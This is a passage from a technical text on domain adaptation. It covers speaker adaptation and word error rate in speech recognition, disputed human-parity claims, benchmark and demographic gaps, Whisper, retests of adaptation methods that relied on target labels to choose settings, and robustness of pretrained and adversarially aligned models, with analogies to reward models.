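| General model, adapted | 13.9% | 8.7% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

Two minutes of speech removed 37% of the errors. Starting from separate models for men and women, which are closer to each speaker, lowered the two-minute error rate further, to 7.5%. With 30 minutes of speech, starting from either the general model or the separate ones gave no real advantage over training on the speaker alone. This follows from the formula, because the old mean counts for less as frames accumulate.

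MAP has a weakness when speech is scarce. If a sound never occurs in the new speech, its mean does not move. Leggetter and Woodland (1995), in *Maximum likelihood linear regression for speaker adaptation*, solved this by moving many means together:

$$\mu' = A\mu + b$$

All the means in a group share the same matrix $A$ and vector $b$, and the method chooses the values that make the new speech most probable. Their recogniser had 10,668 means of 39 numbers each, or about 416,000 numbers in total. One matrix and one vector contain only 1,560 numbers, but they can adjust all the means, including those for sounds the speaker has not yet made.

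The general recogniser had an error rate of 4.3%, and one trained on 600 sentences from the speaker had 1.8%. Adapting the general recogniser with just three sentences, about 11 seconds of speech, lowered its error rate. With 15 sentences and a single transformation, the error rate fell to 3.2%. With 40 sentences, about two and a half minutes of speech, there was enough data to estimate 15 separate transformations for different groups of sounds. This lowered the error rate to 2.7%, closing nearly two thirds of the gap between the general recogniser and the one trained on the speaker.

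These figures come from adapting the recogniser with correct transcripts of the new speech. When Leggetter and Woodland used the recogniser's own transcripts instead, errors still fell by 32%, compared with 37%. They explain that the difference was small because the transcripts were mostly right and because each transformation pools so many sounds that a few wrong words do little damage. Parsers trained on their own output usually had neither advantage.

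### Why speaker adaptation worked

Part of the explanation is that people supply target data whenever they dictate to a recogniser, and the method has only a few parameters to estimate from that data. *Speaker Adaptation*, a lecture in the University of Edinburgh's speech recognition course, still teaches both methods and lists a small number of speaker-dependent parameters as desirable.

The labelling rule also stays the same, since for every speaker a correct transcript contains the words that person said. The link between sounds and words does vary, because the same sound may be "pin" from one speaker and "pen" from another, but adaptation gives the model information about who is speaking, which resolves the conflict. In the experiment with meeting invitations, by contrast, two people could respond differently to the same invitation and both be right.

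A reward model could also have a small set of parameters for each rater. This would work as well as speaker adaptation only if differences in preference were as regular as differences between voices. A longer vocal tract affects many sounds in a similar way, but a rater who prefers short answers may judge medical advice much as other raters do.

### Word error rate

The standard score for a recogniser is its word error rate. To calculate it, researchers line up the output with a human transcript and count the substituted words $S$, the deleted words $D$ and the inserted words $I$. They then divide by $N$, the number of words in the human transcript:

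$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "please call me back on Monday" and the recogniser outputs "please do call him back Monday". It has inserted "do", substituted "him" for "me" and deleted "on". That makes three errors for six spoken words, a word error rate of 50%. The rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words.

The error rate counts every word equally, so writing "him" for "me" adds as much to it as writing "a" for "the". It also depends on spelling conventions. When IBM researchers removed the full stops from abbreviations such as "T. V." in both the transcripts and the output, the error rate on one test set fell from 8.0% to 7.1%, even though the recognised words were the same. This is a small change in labelling rules, and a short program can correct it, unlike the conflict over enzyme names in parsing.

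### The parity claims of 2016 and 2017

Switchboard is a collection of telephone calls in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that Microsoft's recogniser had matched professional transcribers on a standard test set of these calls and on CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives. A few months later, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) presented a better recogniser from IBM but concluded that the system had not reached human parity.

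| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best of IBM's transcribers | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's lead over its transcribers on Switchboard was about 20 words out of 21,400. The bigger disagreement is over how accurately people transcribe. To measure ordinary professional work, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft added the test calls to a commercial transcription firm's weekly workload without comment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. IBM's three transcribers first studied the official transcription guidelines and listened to the audio three or four times. A fourth person then checked their work.

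Most of the difference on CallHome came from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. Xiong and colleagues themselves suggested that pressure to work quickly might explain such omissions. IBM's figure in the table is for the best of three transcribers, which favours the human side a little, but even the weakest of the three had an error rate of 7.8% on CallHome, well below that of both machines. So the 2016 recogniser was about as accurate as a transcriber doing a routine job, but on informal calls it was much less accurate than a careful one.

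Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. The test therefore measured something closer to speaker-adapted recognition than to recognition of unfamiliar speakers. A reward model tested on new pairs labelled by its original raters would have a similar advantage.

CallHome was closer to a real change of domain. IBM's acoustic training data included 1,960 hours of calls collected in the style of Switchboard and only 15 hours of CallHome. The recogniser's error rate nearly doubled from Switchboard to CallHome, while the error rate of IBM's best transcriber rose by a third. Microsoft's transcribers also made nearly twice as many errors on CallHome, so how the recogniser compares with people again depends on which transcribers we use as the standard.

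Another test set, from 2003, gives a better idea of how much the familiar speakers helped. Its calls were similar to the training data, and none came from CallHome. IBM's recogniser had an error rate of 8.0% on this set, compared with 5.5% on Switchboard. Some of the difference may be because the 2003 calls were harder, but Xiong and colleagues cite disagreement of only 4.1% to 4.5% between very careful transcribers of data from that set. Saon and colleagues considered 8%, their rough average over six test sets, a more realistic measure of their system.

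### Recognisers outside their benchmarks

By 2020, published error rates on some benchmarks were as low as 2% or 3%. In *WER we are and WER we think we are*, Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues (2020) argued that such figures gave a false impression that speech recognition was mostly solved. They ran three commercial recognisers on 50 real call-centre conversations about travel bookings, finance, insurance and telecommunications, and found error rates of 16.5% to 19.2%.

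They also ran the same recognisers on the public benchmarks. The error rates were 10.2% to 11.6% on Switchboard and 15.9% to 18.6% on CallHome, so the call-centre conversations were only slightly harder than CallHome. The best published systems had reached about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome. Much of the gap between published error rates and those in real use therefore comes from how researchers run the benchmarks, rather than from the recordings.

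Szymański and colleagues give two likely reasons. Research systems usually receive recordings already cut into stretches of speech, while the commercial ones had to find the speech in five-minute recordings. Research systems also tend to use a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the previous ones, and to train it on text from the same benchmark. For legal reasons, the team did not release the calls or name the vendors, so nobody else can check the figures. The calls also contained only 2.2 hours of speech.

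In a larger study at Facebook, *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of neural network on each of five public datasets, then on all five together. They tested each version on the public datasets and on social media videos that were in none of the training data. The table shows some of the word error rates, all without a separate language model. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings.

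| Training data | LibriSpeech (clean) | TED talks | Switchboard | Noisy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 2.7% | 13.0% | 27.6% | 37.6% |
| TED talks, 452 hours | 12.4% | 7.9% | 23.6% | 32.0% |
| Telephone calls, 2,300 hours | 14.4% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 33.8% |
| All five datasets, about 4,500 hours | 2.5% | 5.7% | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Videos, 5,000 hours | – | – | – | 19.1% |

The recogniser trained on audiobooks made ten times as many errors on telephone calls as on audiobooks. Training on TED talks worked better for the videos than training on audiobooks did, even though the talks provided less than half as many hours of speech, so the kind of speech mattered as well as the amount.

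The pooled model did at least as well as the specialist on all five public datasets, whereas Daumé's biomedical tagger got worse when he added newspaper text. Pooling speech datasets is safer because transcribers of telephone calls and of audiobooks are doing nearly the same task, so the extra hours of speech help a recogniser even when the recordings sound different.

A small amount of target data helped a lot here too. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained the pooled model further with added noise and echo, then trained it on one hour of transcribed videos. Its error rate on noisy videos fell to 18.8%, slightly lower than that of the model trained on 5,000 hours of videos. With ten hours, the error rate was 17.8%, and a pooled model without the noise and echo training did equally well.

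Speech from distant microphones was much harder to recognize. On CHiME-6, which contains conversations recorded across the room in people's homes, the audiobook model had a word error rate of 79.6%. Pooling reduced this to 56.9%, and the added noise and echo reduced it to 51.7%. A system trained on CHiME-6 itself, which has only about 40 hours of speech, had an error rate of 38.6%. That system also used a language model and the others did not, so the comparison somewhat overstates the value of in-domain training.

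Likhomanenko and colleagues also asked which public test best predicted performance on the videos. Scores on TED talks accounted for 90% of the variation between models. When they fitted all the tests together, the clean LibriSpeech test and the *Wall Street Journal* test received no weight. This is weak evidence that those two tests are uninformative, because the fit used only six models and the method tends to drop tests that overlap with a better one. The advice to report several datasets, including TED talks, is still sound. A high rank on a single reward-model leaderboard can mislead in a similar way.

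### Unequal error rates between groups of speakers

An average can also hide large differences within one test. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by speaker age, speaker gender and recording length.

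The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every recogniser had a gap of roughly this size. Microsoft's, the most accurate overall, had error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. If a transcript with half its words wrong is useless, then 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

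A company that looked only at its overall error rate could easily miss this gap. If one user in ten belonged to the group with a 35% error rate and the rest to the group with 19%, the overall error rate would be 20.6%.

The two groups came from separate interview projects in different parts of the country, so race was not the only difference between them. Koenecke and colleagues therefore counted features of African American Vernacular English, such as "he a pastor" for "he's a pastor", in 150 recordings of Black speakers. Recordings with more of these features tended to have more errors. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used the fewest, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. In Princeville, North Carolina, where they used the most, it was 38%.

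The researchers then tried to find which part of the recognisers was responsible. At least 98% of the words each group spoke were words the recognisers could produce, so missing vocabulary was not the cause. The Black speakers' words were on average easier for three public language models to predict, so grammar did not explain the overall gap either. The models did assign a much lower probability to phrases like "he a pastor" than to the standard versions. The researchers could not test the companies' own language models.

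The gap was just as large on short phrases that speakers in both groups had said in identical words. This is the best evidence that the problem lies in the acoustic model, which links sounds to words. In domain adaptation terms, this is mostly input shift, since the recognisers' training data presumably contained too few examples of one group's pronunciation. Koenecke and colleagues recommend more diverse training data, the standard remedy for that problem.

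Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that African American users felt "othered" by these errors.

### Whisper and broad training data

In 2015, a team at Baidu reported that its recogniser, Deep Speech 2, had an error rate of 5.3% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, compared with 5.8% for people. The team suspected that recognition of clean read speech could improve little further without domain adaptation. By 2021, the best error rate was 1.4%, but models trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a person on other datasets.

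Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, argue that the human and machine scores measured different abilities. People who transcribe LibriSpeech recordings usually have little or no practice on that dataset, so their score measures how well they transcribe unfamiliar recordings. The machine has trained on hundreds of hours from the same source and is therefore tested on recordings similar to its training data. A fairer comparison would test it on datasets it has never trained on.

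Radford and colleagues trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet, about 700 times as much as LibriSpeech provides. Around a sixth of the audio was non-English speech transcribed in its own language, and another large share was non-English speech paired with English translations. They used a standard network design so that improvements would not be confused with the effects of a new architecture.

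The team did little to standardise the transcripts but worked hard to remove bad ones. Many transcripts on the internet are the output of other speech recognisers, and a model trained on them would learn to imitate those recognisers. To find these transcripts, the team used simple clues, such as text entirely in capitals or text with no commas. Developers who train reward models on judgements from other AI models face a similar problem, but it is rarely so easy to tell that a preference between two answers came from a machine.

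Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found that Whisper came close to human accuracy and robustness. They report that it did not beat models specialized for LibriSpeech on that benchmark, but made about half as many errors as those models across a range of other datasets. So the large advantage the specialized models seemed to have on LibriSpeech disappeared on other recordings. Pretraining on broad text has had a comparable effect in language processing.

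Because Whisper had never seen the datasets' spelling conventions, its developers wrote a program to remove harmless differences before counting errors. On several datasets this cut the error rate by up to half, usually because of one quirk in the dataset's transcripts, such as a space inside every contraction. The developers based the program on Whisper's mistakes, and they warn that it could favour Whisper's style of transcription.

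The comparison also does not separate the effects of the data's variety and amount. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits both, and the Facebook results suggest that variety itself matters.

Training on internet transcripts also led early versions of Whisper to add speakers' names, which were almost always wrong. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, but a 30-second recording rarely contains enough information to identify who is speaking, so the model tended to produce a plausible guess. A short period of extra training on transcripts without speaker names fixed the problem. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the problem came from what the transcribers had chosen to write down.

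### Speech recognition in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare speech recognition models on many datasets. As of March 2026, the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) covered 86 models from 26 organisations on 12 datasets. Its developers observe that no model is best at everything and that no single dataset is enough to evaluate a model. According to *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, the leaderboard was created because earlier evaluations used mostly short English recordings. It has separate tracks for English, five other European languages and long recordings, and also reports speed.

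The 2020 error rates for Black speakers and distant microphones come from systems that are several generations old, so they probably overstate today's gaps. But the leaderboard's tracks don't show whether those gaps have closed, because they group recordings by language and length rather than by accent or distance from the microphone. A developer who needs to know has to test on recordings from the relevant speakers and rooms.

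The leaderboard's developers also consider word error rate insufficient by itself. One weakness is that it gives invented words no more weight than misheard ones. Suppose one recogniser mishears 30 short words in a 1,000-word medical interview, such as writing "a" for "the", while another transcribes every word correctly but adds a ten-word sentence about a drug that nobody mentioned. The first has an error rate of 3% and the second 1%, but a doctor would much rather have the first transcript.

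## Adaptation methods retested against tuned baselines and pretrained models

Researchers who develop an adaptation method usually also run the baseline, and they tend to spend more time tuning their own method. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups reran published methods under more equal conditions. Most of the methods did little better than ordinary training, and many of the original results had relied on labels from the target domain that the methods were not supposed to use.

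Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, studied domain generalisation, which is harder than unsupervised adaptation because the model trains on labelled data from several source domains and gets no target data, not even unlabelled inputs. They compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which pools the source domains and minimises the total error. Each algorithm got 20 random hyperparameter settings for every target domain. They ran the whole study three times on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in total.

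With settings chosen by accuracy on held-out source images, ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the unseen domains and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. Pooling had done similarly well in the sentiment experiments. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on a mixture of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Earlier researchers had compared their methods with weak baselines, and much of the improvement over their results probably came from a larger network and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images).

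### Settings chosen with target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as how long to train or how strongly to push source and target features together. Researchers normally try several settings and keep the one that works best on held-out labelled examples. Unsupervised adaptation has no labelled target examples for this, but benchmarks do include target labels because researchers need them to calculate the final score.

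This makes it easy to cheat by accident. A researcher trains a method under 20 settings, scores all 20 runs on the labelled target data and reports the best. None of the runs trained on target labels, but the researcher used those labels to choose which run to report, which someone without target labels could not have done.

Some of the resulting gain is luck. Suppose a method has no effect, so every run has the same true accuracy on target reviews as the source-only baseline, 75%. On a test set of 400 reviews, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If the runs make their mistakes independently, the best of 20 will score about 79% on average, and the best of 100 about 80%. A researcher who ran the baseline once would then report a gain of four or five points, about half of the nine points lost on the Amazon benchmark. Real runs share many of their mistakes,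 so the effect is usually smaller, and researchers could detect it by testing the winner on new target reviews.

Testing on new reviews would not reveal the other part of the gain, which comes from real information in the labels. A clear example comes from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features with which the same classifier is best in every source domain. They tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label differs between domains.

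| Accuracy on Colored MNIST | Settings chosen on source labels | Settings chosen on target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% |

The researchers chose settings on one part of the target images and measured accuracy on another, so luck doesn't explain the 70.2% accuracy. Some version of IRM did work, but finding it required target labels. Colored MNIST was also the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain affected the labelling rule.

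Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, checked how often researchers use target labels to choose settings. Of the 49 papers they examined from leading conferences, 35 had official code, and the code for 30 of those used the full set of target labels to choose settings. Six of the papers named a label-free method for choosing settings, but the code for five of them used target labels.

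They then retested algorithms from 20 papers on 19 transfers between image collections, trying 100 random settings for each algorithm on each transfer. At first they used target labels to choose every method's settings, but the gains still shrank. On OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the largest average lead over a source-only model on any transfer was 32.5 points in papers from 2021 and 12.7 points in the retest. The largest lead over DANN, a 2016 method that trains features to look alike in both domains, fell from 20.3 points to 7.9. Seven of the 29 variants tested averaged lower on OfficeHome than the source-only model.

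Without target labels, the results were much worse. The best of four label-free measures gave the highest scores to models that made confident predictions but spread them across all the classes. When Musgrave and colleagues used it to choose the algorithm, settings and stopping point, the chosen models averaged 68.7% over eleven transfers, compared with 82.6% when they chose with target labels. The source-only models averaged 71.5% on the same transfers, though on a different sample of target images. A user with no target labels might therefore have done better by not adapting.

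Committing to one algorithm in advance may work better. MCC, one of the strongest algorithms, lost only 3.3 points on average when the researchers chose its settings by a label-free estimate of target error. But some other pairings of algorithm and measure lost more than 20 points, and the researchers needed target labels to find out which pairings were good. Measures of the distance between domains don't solve this problem because they can't be directly related to a model's accuracy, as *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* (2023) points out.

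Adaptation can still help when researchers choose settings fairly, without using target labels. In *SKADA-Bench* (2024), which covers several types of data, 9 adaptation methods ranked above the source-only model under this condition, compared with 11 when the researchers used target labels to choose settings.

If a developer has some target labels, Musgrave and colleagues recommend training on them, which makes the problem supervised adaptation. They also suggest that money spent on unreliable label-free selection might be better spent on labelling. This seems right for reward models too.

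### Retests on text

Both audits used only images. Choosing the best of many runs inflates scores on any kind of data, but the size of the gains on images is weak evidence of their size on text. Many image methods depend on augmentation, for example, and automatically altering a sentence without changing its meaning is much harder than cropping a photo.

*Strong Baselines for Neural Semi-supervised Learning under Domain Shift* (Ruder and Plank, 2018) retested older methods on the Amazon reviews and on the web text from the 2012 parsing contest. The most successful was tri-training, which dates from 2005. It starts with three models trained on different random samples of the labelled source data. When two models give an unlabelled example the same label, the third trains on the example with that label. This continues until the models stop changing, and the final answer is their majority vote.

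On the Amazon reviews, the source-only model averaged 76.14%, DANN 76.26%, self-training 77.35% and tri-training 79.05%. The selection problem affects these figures, because the setup included 200 labelled target reviews for validation. The DANN score also came from another paper.

The tagging experiment was a cleaner test, since Ruder and Plank tuned their settings on only one of the five web domains. On the other four, tri-training raised accuracy by about 0.3 points, to just under 91%. But it didn't help with words that appeared in the training data without the tag they now needed. The source-only tagger got between 11% and 25% of these right, depending on the domain, and tri-training did slightly worse in all five. Like self-trained parsers, tri-training's three models could not correct a mistake they all shared.

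Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) used a wider range of data in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a new hospital or a new group of reviewers. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its datasets (five of images, two of text and one of molecules). To keep the test fair, they chose settings using separate labelled validation data, distributed differently from both the training and the test data.

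Most methods did no better than ordinary training. Only two datasets, both of images, showed clear gains. Pretraining on unlabelled tissue slides raised accuracy at detecting tumours in a new hospital's slides from 82.0% to 91.4%, and a form of self-training raised accuracy on satellite images from 34.8% to 37.8%. Nearly all the methods beat ordinary training on a popular benchmark that tests models on sketches after training on photos, so faulty code probably didn't cause the failures elsewhere.

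In one text dataset, models predict whether online comments are toxic and are scored by their accuracy on the demographic group with the worst results. In the other, they predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews and are scored by their accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

| Accuracy | Comments, worst group | Reviews, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 54.2% |
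| Self-training | 66.9% | 52.3% |
| Further pretraining on the unlabelled text | 65.7% | 53.9% |
| DANN | – | 53.3% |
| Ordinary training, with true labels for the extra text | 69.4% | 56.4% |

The last row shows that even correct labels for all the extra text added only two or three points, so these datasets are a poor test of what unlabelled text can do. They measure whether a model works evenly across groups and reviewers more than whether it can move to a new kind of text. Some reviewers may also give four stars where others would give five for the same words, and more reviews from other people would not help a model predict that.

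### Hard targets and damaging shifts

A model's score may fall in a new domain simply because the new domain is harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 in its own domain, A, and 75 in both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 in B, and one trained on C scores 70 in C.

| Target | Trained on A | Trained on the target | Drop from the source score | Drop from the in-domain ceiling |
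|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The model trained on A scores 15 points lower on B and on C than it does on A. On B, ten of those points are due to B being harder than A, and only five to training on the wrong domain. On C, the model from A does better than one trained on C. In general, the drop from the source score equals the drop from the ceiling plus the difference between the two in-domain scores.

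Calderon and colleagues measured both drops for 21 models on seven language tasks, covering more than 14,000 shifts. For models fine-tuned on a source domain, differences in difficulty accounted for at least three quarters of the variation in the source drop on five of the seven tasks. Some of that correlation follows from the definition of the source drop, which includes the difference in difficulty. More informatively, the drop from the ceiling varied much less on most tasks.

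Some real losses were still large. On question answering, one fine-tuned model averaged 82.0 in its own domain and 81.7 in other domains. But its average fell from 73.3 to 49.4 when the task was to find the aspects of a product that a review mentions and decide whether the review praises each one. Every domain served as both source and target, so differences in difficulty between domains cancel out in these averages. The aspect data came from several separate collections, and differences in annotation may account for some of the loss.

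Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, looked for difficult shifts when they built a benchmark called BOSS. They trained a model on Amazon reviews, where it scored 90.9%, and tested it on six other sentiment datasets. The model averaged 57.5% on the three they put in the benchmark and 92.5% on the three they left out. Two of the omitted datasets had no neutral class, which made them easier. One of the included datasets contains sentences that people wrote to fool a model.

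Yuan and colleagues found that five methods designed for robustness gave no significant improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. They argue that easy test sets make models look more robust than they are. Difficult test sets are indeed more useful for comparing methods, but a benchmark built from them will exaggerate how much performance usually drops when the domain changes. Similarly, a reward model that agrees with raters on 75% of mathematics answers and 65% of short stories has not necessarily transferred badly, since people may agree less about stories. To find out, a developer would need to compare it with a reward model trained on preferences about stories.

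### What pretraining changed

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained models with older kinds of model on seven datasets. BERT, an early pretrained model, was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another in telephone conversations. It scored 81.4% on such conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face talk. On another task, judging how similar two sentences are, an older type of network scored more than 35% lower in the new domain, while a pretrained model scored slightly higher. Larger models were no more robust, but more varied pretraining text seemed to help, much as varied recordings did for Whisper.

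The robustness advantage of pretrained models had limits. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, found that pretrained models were less robust than older ones when some of the data was noisy. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) found that fine-tuned models roughly matched their in-domain accuracy on 14 out-of-domain test sets but fell well short of it on many others.

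In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) trained parsers on the *Wall Street Journal* with and without BERT to test whether pretraining helps more outside the training domain than inside it.

| F-score | Without BERT | With BERT | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 93.3 | 95.6 | 35% |
| Brown (mostly fiction) | 88.0 | 93.1 | 42% |
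| Web text | 82.2 | 88.7 | 37% |
| Genia (biomedical) | 82.7 | 87.5 | 28% |

Errors fell by roughly a third everywhere, so pretraining had made the parser better in general. The parser still made about 2.6 times as many errors on web text as on news, but the gap between them narrowed from 11.1 points to 6.9. This is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues, who were looking at the gap in points.

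BERT improved parsing more than adaptation ever had. On the test sets from the 2012 contest, where the best phrase-structure system had scored 83.5, the best parser with BERT scored 89.6 without being adapted to web text. Scores improved least on Genia, a set of biomedical abstracts. Fried and colleagues suggest this may be because BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which are unlike those abstracts. Genia's different annotation rules probably matter too.

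Larger language models can do a task from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Calderon and colleagues gave GPT-4 four examples from a source domain and compared it with the best fine-tuned model.

| Average score | Sentiment, same domain | Sentiment, other domains | Aspects, same domain | Aspects, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 95.5 | 91.7 | 74.4 | 47.2 |
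| GPT-4 with four examples | 95.2 | 94.7 | 51.0 | 47.9 |

GPT-4 was clearly more robust on sentiment. Its drop on aspects was also small, but mainly because its in-domain score was already low. Four examples from the same domain were apparently not enough to teach it what the annotators wanted.

These models are several generations old, so their losses are not an estimate for today's best models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures, without labels, changes in the prompts that users send to deployed models. Current models cover far more words and styles, so they should lose much less from input shift, but this coverage doesn't determine which labelling rule they should follow.

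Developers can also continue pretraining on unlabelled text from the target domain. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, found that this improved results on eight classification tasks in biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews. Their classifiers also had labelled examples from the target task, so the experiment doesn't show that unlabelled text can replace labels. Sagawa and colleagues found no benefit, and suggest this is because BERT's original training text was already similar to their comments and reviews.

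### Fine-tuning that distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compares updating all of a model's parameters with training only its last layer. The paper proves, for a simplified linear model, that full fine-tuning does worse on the target domain when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

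For example, suppose each input has two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The pretrained feature is $x_1 + x_2$, which is also the correct output. $x_2$ is always zero in source examples, and $x_1$ is always zero in target examples. The last layer multiplies the feature by a weight $v$, which starts at 0.

If training changes only $v$, then $v$ rises to 1 and the model is correct in both domains. If training can also change the feature, gradient descent in small steps ends with $v = 0.79$ and the feature $1.27x_1 + x_2$. The source outputs are still correct, because 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1. But the target outputs are $0.79x_2$, which is 21% too low, because training on the source data does not raise the coefficient of $x_2$ to compensate.

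Training only the last layer usually gives lower accuracy on the source domain than full fine-tuning, which can improve features that are not quite right for the task. Kumar and colleagues explain why training the last layer first and then the whole model can ease this trade-off between source accuracy and feature distortion. In the example, $v$ would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so no error would be left to distort the feature. Anchoring a reward model to its pretrained features is another way to limit such distortion.

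## Domain-invariant features, from sentiment classifiers to reward models

The Ben-David bound suggests using unlabelled target text to train a model whose internal features look the same for source and target inputs. The divergence between the domains is then small, and a low source error should carry over to the target as long as λ is small too. Adversarial adaptation aims to produce such features by adding a second network, the critic. The critic is trained to predict from the features which domain an input came from, while the model is trained to produce features that make those predictions inaccurate.

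Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed DANN, the adversarial method that had little success in the retests on text. It has three parts. A feature extractor turns a review into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses those numbers to classify the sentiment, and a domain classifier uses them to guess whether the review came from the source or the target. The domain classifier learns to guess as well as it can. Meanwhile, the extractor's parameters change so as to reduce

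$$L_{\text{label}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{domain}}$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the sentiment loss on labelled source reviews, $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the domain classifier's loss on reviews from both domains, and α sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, increasing the domain classifier's loss improves the extractor's objective. If the source is books and the target is kitchen appliances, a feature that responds to the word "novel" reveals the domain, so training tends to weaken it. A feature that responds to praise of any kind tends to survive because it helps the label predictor and reveals little about the domain.

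The table shows average accuracy over the twelve Amazon pairs with either the original word counts or features from an autoencoder trained on unlabelled reviews.

| | Word counts | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| Neural network without the domain classifier | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| DANN | 76.3% | 81.3% |

Adversarial training improved the network by 0.2 points when its inputs were word counts and by 1.0 point when they were autoencoder features. The autoencoder itself added about four points. Yet Ganin and colleagues found that its features made the two domains easier to tell apart than the original words did. They acknowledge that this seems to contradict the theory, but strictly it doesn't, because the bound only limits how high the target error can be. The result shows that features can transfer better even when they make the domains easier to tell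 apart.

The comparison was fair in that Ganin and colleagues chose every method's settings without using true target labels. They trained a second classifier on the adapted model's predictions for the target data, then tested it on the source. Their method did much better on some image tasks. When they moved a digit recogniser from computer-generated numbers to photographs of house numbers, the method closed almost 80% of the gap between the source-only baseline and the in-domain ceiling.

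A domain classifier that is nearly always right gives the extractor little guidance, because small changes to the features hardly affect its output. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced it with a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance the source features would have to move to match the distribution of the target features. On the Amazon pairs, their method averaged 82.4%, compared with 80.7% for DANN and 77.8% for the source-only baseline. However, they reported each method's best results across many settings, so target labels probably influenced the choice of settings.

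The advantage of adversarial training disappeared with a pretrained model. In *UDALM*, Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2021) fine-tuned BERT on labelled source reviews alone and averaged 89.9% accuracy. Further pretraining on target reviews raised this to 90.8%. When they then fine-tuned the further-pretrained model adversarially, it averaged only 87.7% and did worse than the source-only model on all twelve domain pairs. They found the training unstable even after tuning the weight of the adversarial term with some care.

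### Aligned features with opposite labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that perfectly aligned features can make a solvable problem impossible. In their example, each input is a single number, between −1 and 0 in the source domain and between 1 and 2 in the target domain. The correct label is 1 for inputs between −½ and 1½ and 0 otherwise, so one simple rule is right in both domains. The feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input.

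| Inputs | Correct label | Position after the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Source, −1 to −½ | 0 | 0 to ½ |
| Source, −½ to 0 | 1 | ½ to 1 |
| Target, 1 to 1½ | 1 | 0 to ½ |
| Target, 1½ to 2 | 0 | ½ to 1 |

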